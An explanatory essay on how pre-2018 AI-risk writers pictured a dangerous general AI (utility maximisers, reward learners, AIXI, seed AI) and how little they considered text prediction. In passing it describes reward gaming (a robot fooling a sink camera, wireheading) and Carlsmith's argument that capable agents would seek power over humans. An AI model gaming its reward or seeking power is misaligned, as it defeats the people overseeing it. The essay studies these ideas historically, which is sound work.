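# What AI-risk writers before 2018 expected a dangerous general AI to be: reward-driven agents, utility maximisers, oracles and the neglect of text prediction

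## What these writers are said to have expected

Between about 2000 and 2017, a small number of philosophers, programmers and computer scientists wrote about the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most of the intellectual work that humans can do. No such machine existed, so they could describe it only in outline. People who look back on that literature often say the writers prepared for the wrong machine. In this account, the writers imagined a reinforcement learning agent, a system that acts in some world, receives a numerical reward, and changes so as to earn more of it. But the first AI systems with broad abilities were language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text.

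*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 essay by someone who has followed the subject since 2009, contains a fairly careful version of the claim. According to the essay, much of the field's thinking between 2001 and late 2022 was about machine-learning systems in the abstract, especially ones trained entirely by reinforcement learning, such as AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games. In 2010 or 2015, people were not trying to make systems safe that drew most of their abilities from Internet text. But the London laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaZero in December 2017, so nobody writing in 2008 or 2014 could have had it in mind. The essay also uses a list of dangers from mid-2022 to represent what most of the field used to believe, which makes it better evidence about 2022 than about 2010.

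Collier gives a different account in *More Was Possible*, a book review from September 2025. She describes the AI in Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog posts of around 2008 as hand-coded, with a separate architecture for each system, and adds that Yudkowsky doubted for years that neural networks would achieve much. If programmers write a machine by hand, they can write its goal by hand too, without training it on rewards. Both accounts describe a machine that had a goal and acted on it, but they disagree about where the goal came from.

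It helps to take the common summary apart. It contains three claims:

1. The dangerous system would be an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions by their expected effect on a goal.
2. Its goal would come from a reward signal, the number that a reinforcement learning system receives from outside after it acts.
3. It would learn in games or simulated worlds.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. A delivery planner whose programmers typed in its goal is an agent in this sense, but it has no reward signal. A program that writes answers and is trained on human raters' marks learns from reward, but it may never have played a game. IBM's Deep Blue only played chess, and its engineers tuned how it scored positions largely by hand.

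The argument that AGI might be catastrophic depends mostly on the claim about agents. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) describes intelligent agency as an extremely powerful force. Agents much more intelligent than humans, if they had problematic objectives, would then plausibly have reasons to seek power over humans as a means to those objectives. The reasoning is the same whether the objectives came from a reward, a programmer or somewhere else. Carlsmith wrote after the first large language models had appeared, so his report is useful for understanding the argument but is little evidence of what anyone had forecast in 2010. The claims about reward and games matter for narrower questions, such as how the goal would go wrong and whether a small experiment in a video game can help anyone understand that.

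The word "expected" is also ambiguous, because a writer can study a danger closely without predicting it. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* describes some of the old worries as intentionally pessimistic security thinking. On that reading, a long analysis of agents may show only that agents looked like the worst case. A passage that gives reasons why engineers would build agents first is much better evidence of a forecast.

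Expectations before 2018 differed from those many people held a few years later. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews from March 2023 to February 2024 about how AI would develop. Many respondents thought the first human-level AI would be of the same broad kind as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, but probably larger, with some new tweaks and "scaffolding". Scaffolding is software, such as AutoGPT, that feeds a model's output back to it so that it can work through a task with many steps.

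### The writers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford that ran from 2005 to 2024. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known academic statement of the worry about dangerous general AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. According to Collier, he at first wanted to build a superintelligence, but soon came to see this as dangerous and refocused the organisation on the danger. In January 2013 the institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2013) because it had sold its yearly conference to Singularity University and agreed to stop sharing a name with the buyer. Nate Soares joined in 2014 and became executive director a year later. MIRI (2025) describes its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research meant to make it possible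 to build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe.

Yudkowsky published much of his thinking on blogs, first on Overcoming Bias, which he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and from 2009 on LessWrong, a group blog and forum that he started. LessWrong's contributors included professional researchers and hobbyists writing under pseudonyms, and they often disagreed, so attributing a belief to LessWrong as a whole requires some care.

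Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician by training, worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and wrote about oracles, machines built only to answer questions. The institute's *Archived Papers* include his *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI* (2013). Paul Christiano came from theoretical computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. He later proposed machines that would imitate a person or act in ways a person would approve of, and in 2017 he joined OpenAI.

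Safety researchers at the laboratories were the last group to take up the problem. They worked at DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and OpenAI, founded in December 2015. Two of the better-known were Jan Leike at DeepMind and Dario Amodei at OpenAI. Unlike most of the earlier writers, they could train a system and see how it went wrong.

These writers read one another and often met, so when several of them describe AGI the same way, their descriptions aren't independent guesses. In November 2012 Yudkowsky and Christiano spent a week at a workshop on logic, probability and reflection with Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google (MIRI, 2013). When Bostrom's book came out in the United States, LessWrong hosted a weekly *Superintelligence* reading group on MIRI's behalf, starting on 15 September 2014.

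The group's 29 weekly topics also give a rough idea of what the book is about. There is a week on whether intelligence and goals can vary independently, one on intermediate goals that would help achieve most final goals, one on oracles and related systems, one on tools, and two on giving a machine human values. No week has reinforcement learning, language or games in its title, although the organiser promised to discuss in the first week why computers play board games so well. The titles are limited evidence, since Bostrom does discuss reward learners in the book, as one of several ways to give a machine values.

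### What AI could do in 2008, 2014 and 2017

In 2008 the famous AI successes were narrow, and people had built many of them by hand. Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Driverless cars had recently finished a race through a mock town in California. In Go, a much harder game for computers than chess, a program called MoGo beat a professional that August, but only after starting with nine extra stones on the board, an enormous advantage. Google's translation service used statistics about phrases in documents that humans had already translated. None of these systems looked much like the beginnings of a general intelligence, so a writer in 2008 who wanted to picture one had few examples to work from.

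By 2014 neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting large numbers of internal weights, had overtaken older methods at recognising objects in photographs. DeepMind had shown in December 2013 that a single design could learn seven Atari video games from the pixels on the screen through reinforcement learning, with the game score as the reward. It played three of them better than a human expert.

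Soon afterwards, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat two of the world's strongest Go players. It beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie, then ranked first, in May 2017. AlphaZero followed that December and learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules.

Someone ranking research programmes in 2017 by how impressive their results were would probably have put games well above text. In 2015, a small network trained to predict Shakespeare one letter at a time could produce speeches with the right layout, plausible names and archaic-sounding language, but almost no meaning. In June 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design used in later language models, and presented it mainly as a better way to translate.

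### Reward, value and prediction

A father pays his daughter five pounds whenever he looks into the kitchen and finds it clean. The daughter gets a reward for the result, while the father values the result itself and would want a clean kitchen even if he weren't paying for it. An aunt who has read years of the family's letters tries to guess how the newest one continues after the words "The kitchen is". She is predicting what someone would write about the result, and if the family usually complains, "filthy" is a good guess, even if she would like the kitchen to be clean.

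On an ordinary day it can be hard to tell the daughter from the father, since both wash up. But if the father leaves his wallet on the table, a daughter who cares only about money can take it and skip the dishes. The father gains nothing by taking his own money, and the wallet doesn't help the aunt with her guess. The payments also don't determine what the daughter wants. After a year of them she may want money, she may have come to like a tidy room, or she may wash up out of habit and think about something else.

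Reinforcement learning puts the daughter's arrangement into a loop. At each step the system receives an observation and chooses an action. Its surroundings change, and some piece of code computes a reward, a single number. A learning algorithm then adjusts the system so that actions which led to a high total of reward become more likely the next time. The total usually counts later rewards for less, by a factor γ a little below 1:

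G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A kitchen robot might earn a single reward of 1 when the sink is empty, with the discount factor γ set at 0.9. The total is 1 if its first action empties the sink, but 0.9³, or about 0.73, if the sink is empty only after the fourth action, so training favours the quicker method. If the reward is computed only from a camera image of the sink, the robot earns as much for putting dirty plates in a cupboard as for putting clean ones there.

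The father's position corresponds to a utility function, a rule that scores states or histories of the world. An agent with a utility function U considers each available action a, estimates how probable each outcome s would be, and picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

Suppose an agent scores a clean kitchen at 10 and a flooded one at −40. Running an old dishwasher gives a clean kitchen nine times in ten and a flood the tenth time, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5. Washing up by hand always works but leaves everyone tired, an outcome that scores 7, so the agent washes up by hand. The agent receives no reward during this calculation. It scores outcomes before it acts, including outcomes it has never experienced, and in principle programmers could write both the probabilities (P) and the utilities (U) without training anything.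 MIRI's writers had something like this in mind, and they said in print that they did not mean a reinforcement learner.

The first stage in making a language model, as *LLMs roleplay characters* explains, is to train a "base model" on an enormous amount of Internet text so that it can continue a passage. During training, the model is given a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The penalty is −log P(the token that actually came next). Suppose the text so far is "I came downstairs and the sink was", and the model gives "full" a probability of 0.5 and "empty" 0.1. The penalty, in natural logarithms, is about 0.69 if the next word is "full" and about 2.30 if it is "empty". In either case, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the word that occurred more probable.

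That penalty does not measure anything about the kitchen itself. The model also has no influence over what it sees next in this stage, because the document continues the same way whatever the model guesses, whereas the robot's actions affect what it observes next. When people use the model, its output does become part of its input, because software picks a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Some later writers concluded that such a system fits none of the categories in the older literature.

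Developers usually also train the chatbots that people use with reinforcement learning, after the base model is finished. The amount of this training is increasing, according to *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, though most of the models' raw ability still comes from predicting text.

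## How they thought general AI would be built, and where text prediction stood

Nobody knew how to build AGI between 2000 and 2017, and the people writing about its dangers usually admitted this. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) tells readers not to expect a blueprint, because none existed and he wouldn't have published one if it had. But they discussed several routes in some detail: a program that rewrites its own code, a simulated rerun of evolution, a copy of a human brain, and a network that learns much as a child does. They also knew that programs could learn from text.

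### A program that improves itself

In long documents written between 2000 and 2002, Yudkowsky proposed a "seed AI", a program that starts out with modest abilities but understands its own code well enough to improve it. Programmers would design the mind in layers, from code and senses up to concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He also wanted the machine to have something like a sense organ for program code, so that it could notice a flaw as easily as people see a dent in a car.

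Bostrom compares the seed AI with an older idea, the "child machine" that Alan Turing suggested in 1950. Turing wanted to write a simple program that could learn, and then educate it. A child machine accumulates knowledge but keeps roughly the same design, while a seed AI changes its own design. At first the seed AI might improve through trial and error or with its programmers' help. Later it would understand itself well enough to invent new algorithms, and each version would be better than the last at designing the next one. Bostrom (2009), in a short essay also called *Superintelligence*, considers a scenario in which this loop produces a radically superhuman machine within weeks or even hours.

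On this view, there might be very few visible signs of progress before general AI arrived. Bostrom thought that attempts at AGI might fail almost completely until someone added the last missing component. He considered it conceivable, though unlikely, that someone would soon have the right insight and write a seed AI on an ordinary personal computer. Language models instead needed enormous amounts of text and computing, and people could watch them improve from one version to the next.

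The seed AI was also partly a plan, since Yudkowsky's institute at first hoped to build one itself and could choose a design it understood, including the goal. His early documents are therefore good evidence of how he thought people *should* build AGI, but weaker evidence of what he thought other laboratories would do.

### Evolution and copied brains

The second chapter of *Superintelligence* covers five broad routes to greater-than-human intelligence: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation (scanning a brain and running a model of it on a computer), biological improvements to human brains, links between brains and computers, and better networks and organisations. Bostrom didn't need to predict which would succeed, because having several routes makes it more likely that at least one works. He thought a modern AGI would need to learn as part of its core design, and probably also to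 handle uncertainty and form useful concepts from what it sensed.

One way to build general AI without much insight would be to copy evolution. Bostrom estimates that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons between them. Simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron was. The fastest supercomputer in September 2013 performed 3.39 × 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers had recently been getting ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 97 to 184 years.

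A deliberate search for intelligence could waste much less effort than evolution, which also selects for things like resistance to parasites. Bostrom thought this might reduce the effort needed by five orders of magnitude or by twenty-five, and that nobody could say which. Evolution's success on Earth also doesn't show that it is likely to produce intelligence, because people can only find themselves on a planet where it did.

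Paul Christiano took the possibility more seriously when the LessWrong reading group reached this chapter in September 2014. In a comment on Katja Grace's notes for that week, *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, he guessed that 500 billion dollars would buy enough computing to get within 10 to 20 orders of magnitude of Bostrom's figure. He thought a shortcut like backpropagation might save ten orders of magnitude by itself. Backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network, works out how every weight in the network contributed to an error, whereas evolution tries out one creature at a time. He put the chance that a clean theory of evolution would make the project tractable straight away at more than 1%. Another participant doubted that computing was the main obstacle, because someone would still have to devise a series of tests that general intelligence passes and specialised tricks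 don't.

Several writers also thought this route was a bad idea even if it worked. The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014) calls both brute computing force and AI modelled loosely on the brain undesirable, because either could succeed without the builders fully understanding what they had built.

Whole brain emulation needs less theory than the other routes but far better equipment. A machine would slice and scan a preserved brain, software would turn the images into a map of neurons and connections, and a powerful computer would run the result. Bostrom was confident this wouldn't happen within fifteen years. Biologists had mapped the connections among all 302 neurons of a roundworm, *C. elegans*, by the mid-1980s, but in 2014 nobody had emulated even the worm, partly because researchers didn't know how strong each connection was. Bostrom cited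 an assessment that the technology for human brains might be ready around the middle of the century.

An emulated person would start out with roughly human motives. Bostrom expected most other AIs to be extremely alien, with no love, hate or pride unless someone made a great effort to build them in. That is reasonable to expect of a machine that has evolved in a simulation or written its own code. It's less obvious for a machine that learns to continue human writing, because predicting a novel or a letter requires it to reproduce at least the outward signs of love and pride. Learning to reproduce those signs may or may not give it anything like the motives.

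### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In November and December 2008 Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about these routes on Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a small team might find a few deep insights and build an AI that improved itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson, an economist, thought this was unlikely because past growth had come from many innovations that people traded and copied. He expected AI projects to share their improvements too. He also thought that emulated brains would probably come before AI designed from scratch.

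Much of the dispute was about how far intelligence depends on good design and how far on knowing a lot. Hanson defended Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat had started in 1984, whose staff typed in common-sense facts by hand. On this view, AI programs learned slowly because they knew so little. Once people had typed in enough facts, the system would be able to read and ask questions, and could then learn the rest for itself. Yudkowsky had long complained about such programs. A programmer can label a piece of data "apple", but the label helps human readers much more than it helps the program, which may know nothing about apples.

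Yudkowsky was also unimpressed by neural networks. In two posts just before the debate, "Logical or Connectionist AI?" and "Failure By Analogy", he objected to treating them as the natural alternative to logic-based AI. He argued that the failure of one method didn't mean another would work, and that a machine wouldn't necessarily think just because it resembled a brain in some respects.

In Hanson's account of Cyc, people must first supply the knowledge that makes reading possible. Language models instead picked up a great deal of common sense from raw text, without anyone typing in the facts first. This supports Hanson's view that content matters a lot. But the models got that content through one fairly simple learning procedure, which is not what Cyc's defenders had in mind. That somewhat supports people who expected a general method to account for most of an AI's ability.

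### Networks that learn as a child does

Bostrom's earliest account of how to build AGI was more definite than his book. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) said that entering facts into a machine by hand, as Cyc's staff did, was unlikely to persuade sceptics that superintelligence could come soon. He preferred to copy the brain's basic principles. Engineers would give an artificial neural network cameras, microphones and touch sensors, and perhaps robot limbs and a speaker. The network would learn as a child does, by interacting with adults and objects. He made "a wild guess" that scientists would know enough about the brain to do this in about fifteen years, by around 2012. In a 2008 postscript, he clarified that he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

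The brain's flexibility suggested that one learning method might do many jobs, in which case engineers might not need to design each ability separately. Bostrom mentions an experiment in which scientists rerouted the nerves of newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and that part became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can use the visual part of the brain to read Braille.

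Bostrom once thought that one simple learning rule would probably not be enough to make AGI, and that the machine would also need at least "reward-induced learning". But reward was one of perhaps two or three learning rules, and the learner he described talked to people and lived in the real world rather than in a game.

He also explained why he didn't expect backpropagation to lead to general AI. It worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, but training time rose steeply as networks grew. It also needed someone to specify the error for every output neuron. He couldn't see where such detailed feedback would come from outside a few well-defined tasks.

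Text can supply the target outputs that backpropagation needs. Suppose a network has an output for each of 50,000 possible words and the next word in a document is "rain". The target is 1 for "rain" and 0 for every other word, so the error for each output can be calculated exactly without a person marking the answer. Any written word can be used as a training example in this way. Language models use backpropagation on networks with billions of weights, so both of the obstacles Bostrom named could be overcome. His paper shows that he considered the training method and doubted it, but that doesn't mean he considered text prediction and doubted it too.

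Jacob Cannell returned to the brain's flexibility in a June 2015 LessWrong post, "The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine". He contrasted an older view, that evolution built the brain as many specialised modules, with a newer one, that most of the brain is general learning machinery and gets its skills mainly from experience. He thought LessWrong writers had relied too much on the older view, and that it affected their beliefs about AI risk.

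If the newer view is right, the first AGI might well be a large neural network trained on a lot of experience, and it might think more like a person than Yudkowsky or Bostrom supposed. Cannell cited recent successes in deep learning, including DeepMind's game players, as evidence. His account came closer to what happened than most accounts of seed AI did. But his model was still a whole brain, which perceives, acts and has reward systems, so he predicted a brain-like agent rather than a program that continues documents.

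### What AI researchers told Müller and Bostrom

People other than risk writers were also unsure about the route to general AI. Bostrom and Vincent Müller, a philosopher of AI, surveyed four groups between November 2012 and May 2013, asking when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

| Group | People asked | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance |
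|---|---|---|---|
| Participants at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2048 |
| Participants at conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek association for AI | 250 | 26 | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 2050 |

In total, 170 of 549 people (31%) replied. More than two fifths of the replies came from attendees of the AGI conferences, who presumably find AGI more plausible than their colleagues do. Bostrom himself warned against reading much into samples this small.

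The survey also asked which research approaches might contribute most to such a machine, and respondents could choose several. Nearly half chose cognitive science, the most common answer. About 42% chose integrated cognitive architectures (programs that combine memory, planning and other faculties in one design), and the same share chose algorithms learned from neuroscience. About 40% chose artificial neural networks and about 36% chose large data sets. Roughly a third chose methods that were still completely unknown.

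According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the groups gave similar answers except about whole brain emulation. None of the respondents among the most cited authors chose it, but 46% of those from the AGI conferences did. This suggests that interest in emulation was peculiar to the people closest to the risk debate. On neural networks and data, the risk writers didn't obviously differ from the field. Many researchers ticked these two main ingredients of a language model, but someone who ticked "neural networks" in 2013 could have been thinking of a robot or an image recogniser, so we can't tell from their answers how many had text in mind.

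### Why MIRI studied ideal agents

MIRI's papers from this period are full of perfectly rational agents that no one could build. MIRI explained them as a way to study problems that would remain even with unlimited computing power, rather than as a prediction of what AGI would look like. In his July 2015 essay "MIRI's Approach", Nate Soares asked readers to imagine using a computer the size of Jupiter to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. He argued that nobody knew how to write the program, because the programmer would still have to specify what counts as diamond and connect that description to whatever model of the world the machine builds.

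If a problem would remain even with unlimited computing power, the builders are missing an idea, and faster hardware can't supply it. In chess, by comparison, Claude Shannon explained in 1950 how a machine could in principle play perfectly, by following every possible line of play to its end and working backwards. There are far too many possible games for any computer to do this, but the procedure defines a perfect move, and a practical program can approximate it by looking only a few moves ahead. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 47 years later with a much more elaborate version of that approach.

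MIRI wanted the equivalent of Shannon's procedure for an agent with a goal. The diamond problem comes up whether programmers write the machine by hand or evolve it, so MIRI could work on it without knowing which method would succeed. The work also suited people who wanted to understand a machine before switching it on.

Bostrom uses an ideal agent in a similar way and separates it into a learning rule and a decision rule. Under the learning rule, the agent starts with a probability for every way the world could be, giving more to simpler worlds. As evidence comes in, it rules out some worlds and spreads their probability over those that remain. The decision rule then picks the action with the highest expected utility. Bostrom gives a small example to show why nobody could build this agent. Even a universe containing only one black-and-white screen of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has 2^1,000,000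 possible states, more than all the computations anyone expects to take place in the observable universe.

Bostrom says that the ideal agent's learning rule doesn't give you an agent until you add the decision rule. A system that only predicts text has something like the learning rule but no utility function, so the ideal agent is a good guide to real machines only if they also have something like the decision rule. In chess, for example, Shannon's procedure picks the best move, but a program trained to guess a human player's next move will confidently choose a blunder if most people would blunder in that position.

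### Text in the main documents

In the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that researchers often regard full understanding of natural language as "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a generally intelligent machine. He then surveys what AI could already do, and his account of machine translation is fairly close to how language AI later developed. Older systems depended on grammar rules that linguists wrote by hand, whereas the programmers of newer statistical systems didn't need to speak the languages involved.

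He presents this as a useful application, alongside spam filters and hearing aids. The second chapter covers routes to superintelligence, but its sections on artificial intelligence and emulation don't return to it. The book's index is a crude measure, but it has entries for natural language, machine translation and TextRunner, a program that extracted simple facts from web pages, and none for language models, text prediction or compression. It lists nine page references or ranges for reinforcement learning. In a later chapter Bostrom discusses how an AI could increase its abilities quickly by reading through the Internet, but the AI he describes can already understand text and doesn't acquire that ability from the reading.

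Engineers already had language models by then. "Large Language Models in Machine Translation", a 2007 paper from Google, described models built from as many as two trillion words of text. Such a model counted how often short sequences of words occurred and used the counts to estimate which translation sounded most natural. It could score "strong tea" above "powerful tea", but it used only the previous few words and couldn't follow an argument. So someone who knew about language models in 2014 had no particular reason to see them as an early form of AGI.

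The main headings of MIRI's 2014 technical agenda, by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, are about making agents highly reliable, making them tolerate their designers' errors, and specifying what they should value. MIRI's second agenda, in 2016, was explicitly about systems that resemble the machine learning of the time. Of its eight topics, the nearest to text prediction is how to train a system to imitate humans robustly. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Dario Amodei and colleagues at several institutions published the same summer, mostly illustrates its problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. The headings and the main example show that the researchers organised all three documents around a system with a task to carry out, although a document can mention language without giving it a heading.

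Readers sometimes raised the possibility that a machine might get its intelligence from a huge collection of human writing. In September 2014 a participant in the *Superintelligence reading group* asked whether it was dangerous for Google to use its growing store of human knowledge as a data set for developing AGI. The conversation soon moved on to whether governments should take over such inventions and whether a company would keep its success secret. The group didn't discuss the idea much, though they didn't reject it.

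### Compression and early text generators

There was a serious argument that text prediction could lead to general intelligence, and it was well known in circles close to the risk writers. Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist in Florida who wrote compression software, made it in 1999. A program can compress a text by predicting it. If it gives the next letter a probability p, it needs about −log₂ p bits to store that letter, so a letter it expected with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit and one it expected with probability 1/8 costs 3. For a whole text, the cost is:

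bits = Σ −log₂ P(next letter | all earlier letters)

This is the same penalty used to train a language model, except for the base of the logarithm and the use of letters instead of tokens, and the program that compresses best is also the one that predicts best.

Mahoney then connected prediction to Turing's famous test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. Suppose a program knows how probable every possible conversation between people is. It can then work out how probable any answer is, given a question:

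P(answer | question) = P(question, then answer) / P(question)

A program that compressed human conversation perfectly could pass the Turing test. Such compression requires the correct probability of each reply a person might give. If the program picked its answers with these probabilities, it would reply just as people do, including their mistakes, and the judge could not tell it from a person.

In 2006 Marcus Hutter, whose theory of ideal reward-seeking agents influenced many of the risk writers, offered a prize of up to 50,000 euros for compressing 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. The first winners improved on existing programs by combining many simple predictors. This shows a weakness in the argument as a practical guide, because it covers what a perfect predictor could do but not how much understanding is needed for the next 1% of compression. Clever engineering can provide much of that improvement.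 Scores also included the size of the decompression program, which put large neural networks at a disadvantage.

Hutter and his former student Shane Legg described Mahoney's test favourably in a 2007 paper on measuring machine intelligence. They reported that the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per letter of English while people needed about 1, and attributed the difference to people's knowledge of the world and ability to follow an argument. They also repeated the point about passing Turing's test. Legg found prediction useful as a sign of intelligence, but he and Hutter defined and measured intelligence itself by the reward an agent can earn across a wide range of environments. Legg, who took the dangers of AI seriously, co-founded DeepMind in 2010.

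Daniel Burfoot argued on LessWrong in 2010 and 2011 that researchers should compete to compress large collections of real data, because a theory that captures more of the world's structure should produce a smaller file. His posts were mainly about making AI a proper science and had little to do with what a dangerous machine would look like.

In May 2015, Andrej Karpathy, a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote a popular blog post about networks that predict text one letter at a time. The networks produced imitation Shakespeare, fake mathematics that could almost be typeset, and fake computer code with sensible indentation and mostly matching brackets. Gwern Branwen, a frequent contributor to LessWrong, tried the method that September. He put an author's name at the start of each passage in the training text, hoping that the name alone would later make the network write in that author's style,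 and it worked to some extent. This was an early example of steering a text predictor by choosing the text it continues from.

In a 2017 post called "Better Babblers", Hanson said that much human talk, including many of the student essays he had marked, depends on knowing which words and ideas usually go together. A speaker can sound informed this way without grasping the structure of a subject, and machines were learning to do the same. His argument is a real reason not to treat fluency as a sign of understanding, and it fitted the samples available in 2017 well. But it depends on the machine learning only shallow patterns. Mahoney's argument gives reason to expect that to change, because once a program has learned which words usually go together, it can only predict better by learning something else.

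## AIXI and the machine that maximises reward

Before Marcus Hutter offered his prize for compressing Wikipedia in 2006, he had spent several years on a theory that treats prediction as half of intelligence. It describes AIXI, an ideal agent that works out which computer programs could be producing everything it observes, then acts to collect as much reward as possible. Hutter argued in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (April 2000) that AIXI was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. No computer can run AIXI, but several AI-risk writers used it to work out what a reward-maximising machine would do. This makes it the clearest example for people who say that risk writers expected such a machine.

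### Why reward seemed a good model

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, suggested that most known aspects of intelligence, perhaps all of them, amount to maximising some utility function. Playing chess well, proving a theorem and surviving a winter in the woods would each mean scoring highly on some such function. If so, builders with one machine that was good at earning reward in any environment could set it to any task by changing what they rewarded.

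Builders of a general agent would still need a way to tell it what its task was. Shane Legg and Hutter considered the options in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Builders could fix the goal in the design, but then each machine would have only one. People explain tasks to each other in words, but Legg and Hutter thought a good command of language was too much to assume about agents in general. Dogs, for example, are fairly intelligent, but explanations don't work well on them. They learn tricks for treats, and a reward signal works the same way, without a shared language.

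This argument was sensible in 2007, when few machines could follow instructions outside a narrow subject. It applies less well to a language model, which learns language before anyone gives it a task, so users can type what they want.

Reward also promised a way to control an agent without defining what makes a result good. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hutter and his student Tom Everitt pointed out that an agent's owner only has to give reward in proportion to how satisfied they are. Everitt and Hutter called reinforcement learning the most promising framework then available for controlling generally intelligent agents, but went on to argue that it would fail.

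AIXI also appealed to theorists for the same reason as MIRI's ideal agents: a result about it might hold however engineers built the machine.

### Predicting with every possible program

AIXI gets its predictions from a theory that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Suppose someone writes a computer program by flipping a coin for each bit. They have a 1 in 8 chance of writing any particular three-bit program, and a chance of 2^(−ℓ) of writing any particular program that is ℓ bits long. Solomonoff defined the probability of some data x as the chance that a program written this way would print x, possibly followed by more:

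ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q whose output begins with x

Here ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the probability, and ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits. The predicted probability of the next symbol is the probability of the string with that symbol added, divided by the probability of the string without it. Mahoney found the probability of an answer in the same way.

Suppose the data so far are 010101 and only two programs fit. One is 20 bits long and prints 01 forever, while the other is 25 bits long and prints 010101 and then only 1s. The 20-bit program has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight, so the probability that the next symbol is 0 is 32/33, or about 97%. If a 1 comes next, the 20-bit program no longer fits and drops out. In the full theory, infinitely many programs fit, including absurd ones, and each gets some weight.

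The method learns quickly. The predictor's error at each step can be measured as (1 − the probability it gave to the symbol that came next)². If a 1,000-bit program produces the data, these errors add up to at most ½ × ln 2 × 1,000, or about 347, however long the sequence continues. So the predictor can be badly wrong only a limited number of times, even if it starts with no information about the source. But no computer can calculate ξ exactly, because some programs run for ever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify them in advance.

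In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter describes Solomonoff's method as a solution to all passive prediction problems, meaning those in which the predictor doesn't affect what comes next. The method is uncomputable.

### Choosing actions

An agent does affect what comes next, so Hutter extended the method to programs that take the agent's actions as input. At each step AIXI sends out an action, and its surroundings return an observation and a reward. It picks its action at step k by this rule:

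aₖ = arg maxₐ maxₚ Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(p, q)

V(p, q) = rₖ + rₖ₊₁ + … + rₘ

In these formulas, q is a program that might be running the agent's world. The sum covers every q that would have produced everything the agent has observed so far, given the actions it took, and shorter programs again count for more. A policy, p, specifies what to do whatever the agent observes. V(p, q) is the total reward r that p would earn in world q from the present step k to the last step m. For each possible action a, "maxₚ" finds the best policy that agrees with the agent's past actions and takes action a now. "Arg maxₐ" then picks the action whose best policy has the highest score.

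Suppose two worlds fit what the agent has seen. In one, which takes 20 bits to describe, a left-hand lever gives a reward of 1 every time the agent pulls it and a right-hand lever gives nothing. In the other, which takes 22 bits, the rewards are swapped. The 20-bit world has four times the weight, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. With ten steps left, the agent could try the left lever and switch if it gives no reward. It would then get a total reward of 10 in the more likely world and 9 in the other, or 9.8 on average. Starting with the right lever would average 9.2, so AIXI pulls the left one. It needs no separate rule about exploring, because the calculation already includes what it will learn from the first pull.

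The dangers that risk writers saw in AIXI come from its search for the best policy and from the rewards in V. The weights belong to the predictor, which on its own collects no reward and chooses no action. Hutter makes the same division in *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, where he presents AIXI as a union of two theories, one about passive prediction and one about active decisions. Anyone who worried about AIXI therefore already had an excellent sequence predictor in their model, but thought of it as something that helps an agent plan.

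### A measure of intelligence

If AIXI is the best possible agent, people can rank other agents by the same standard. Legg and Hutter define the intelligence of an agent π as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable environment μ in which the total reward is never more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward there, and K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A high score Υ means that an agent does well in many environments, with the simple ones counting most. Deep Blue plays superb chess but scores very badly because it fails at almost everything else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a trivial program that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and how much reward followed.

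*Universal Intelligence* accepts that an agent might be intelligent in an abstract sense without having any goal, but says that nobody could observe such intelligence and that it would have no practical consequences. Language models make this harder to believe, because people have found uses for systems that only continue text. Someone could still defend the paper's definition of intelligence by counting each useful answer as a reward.

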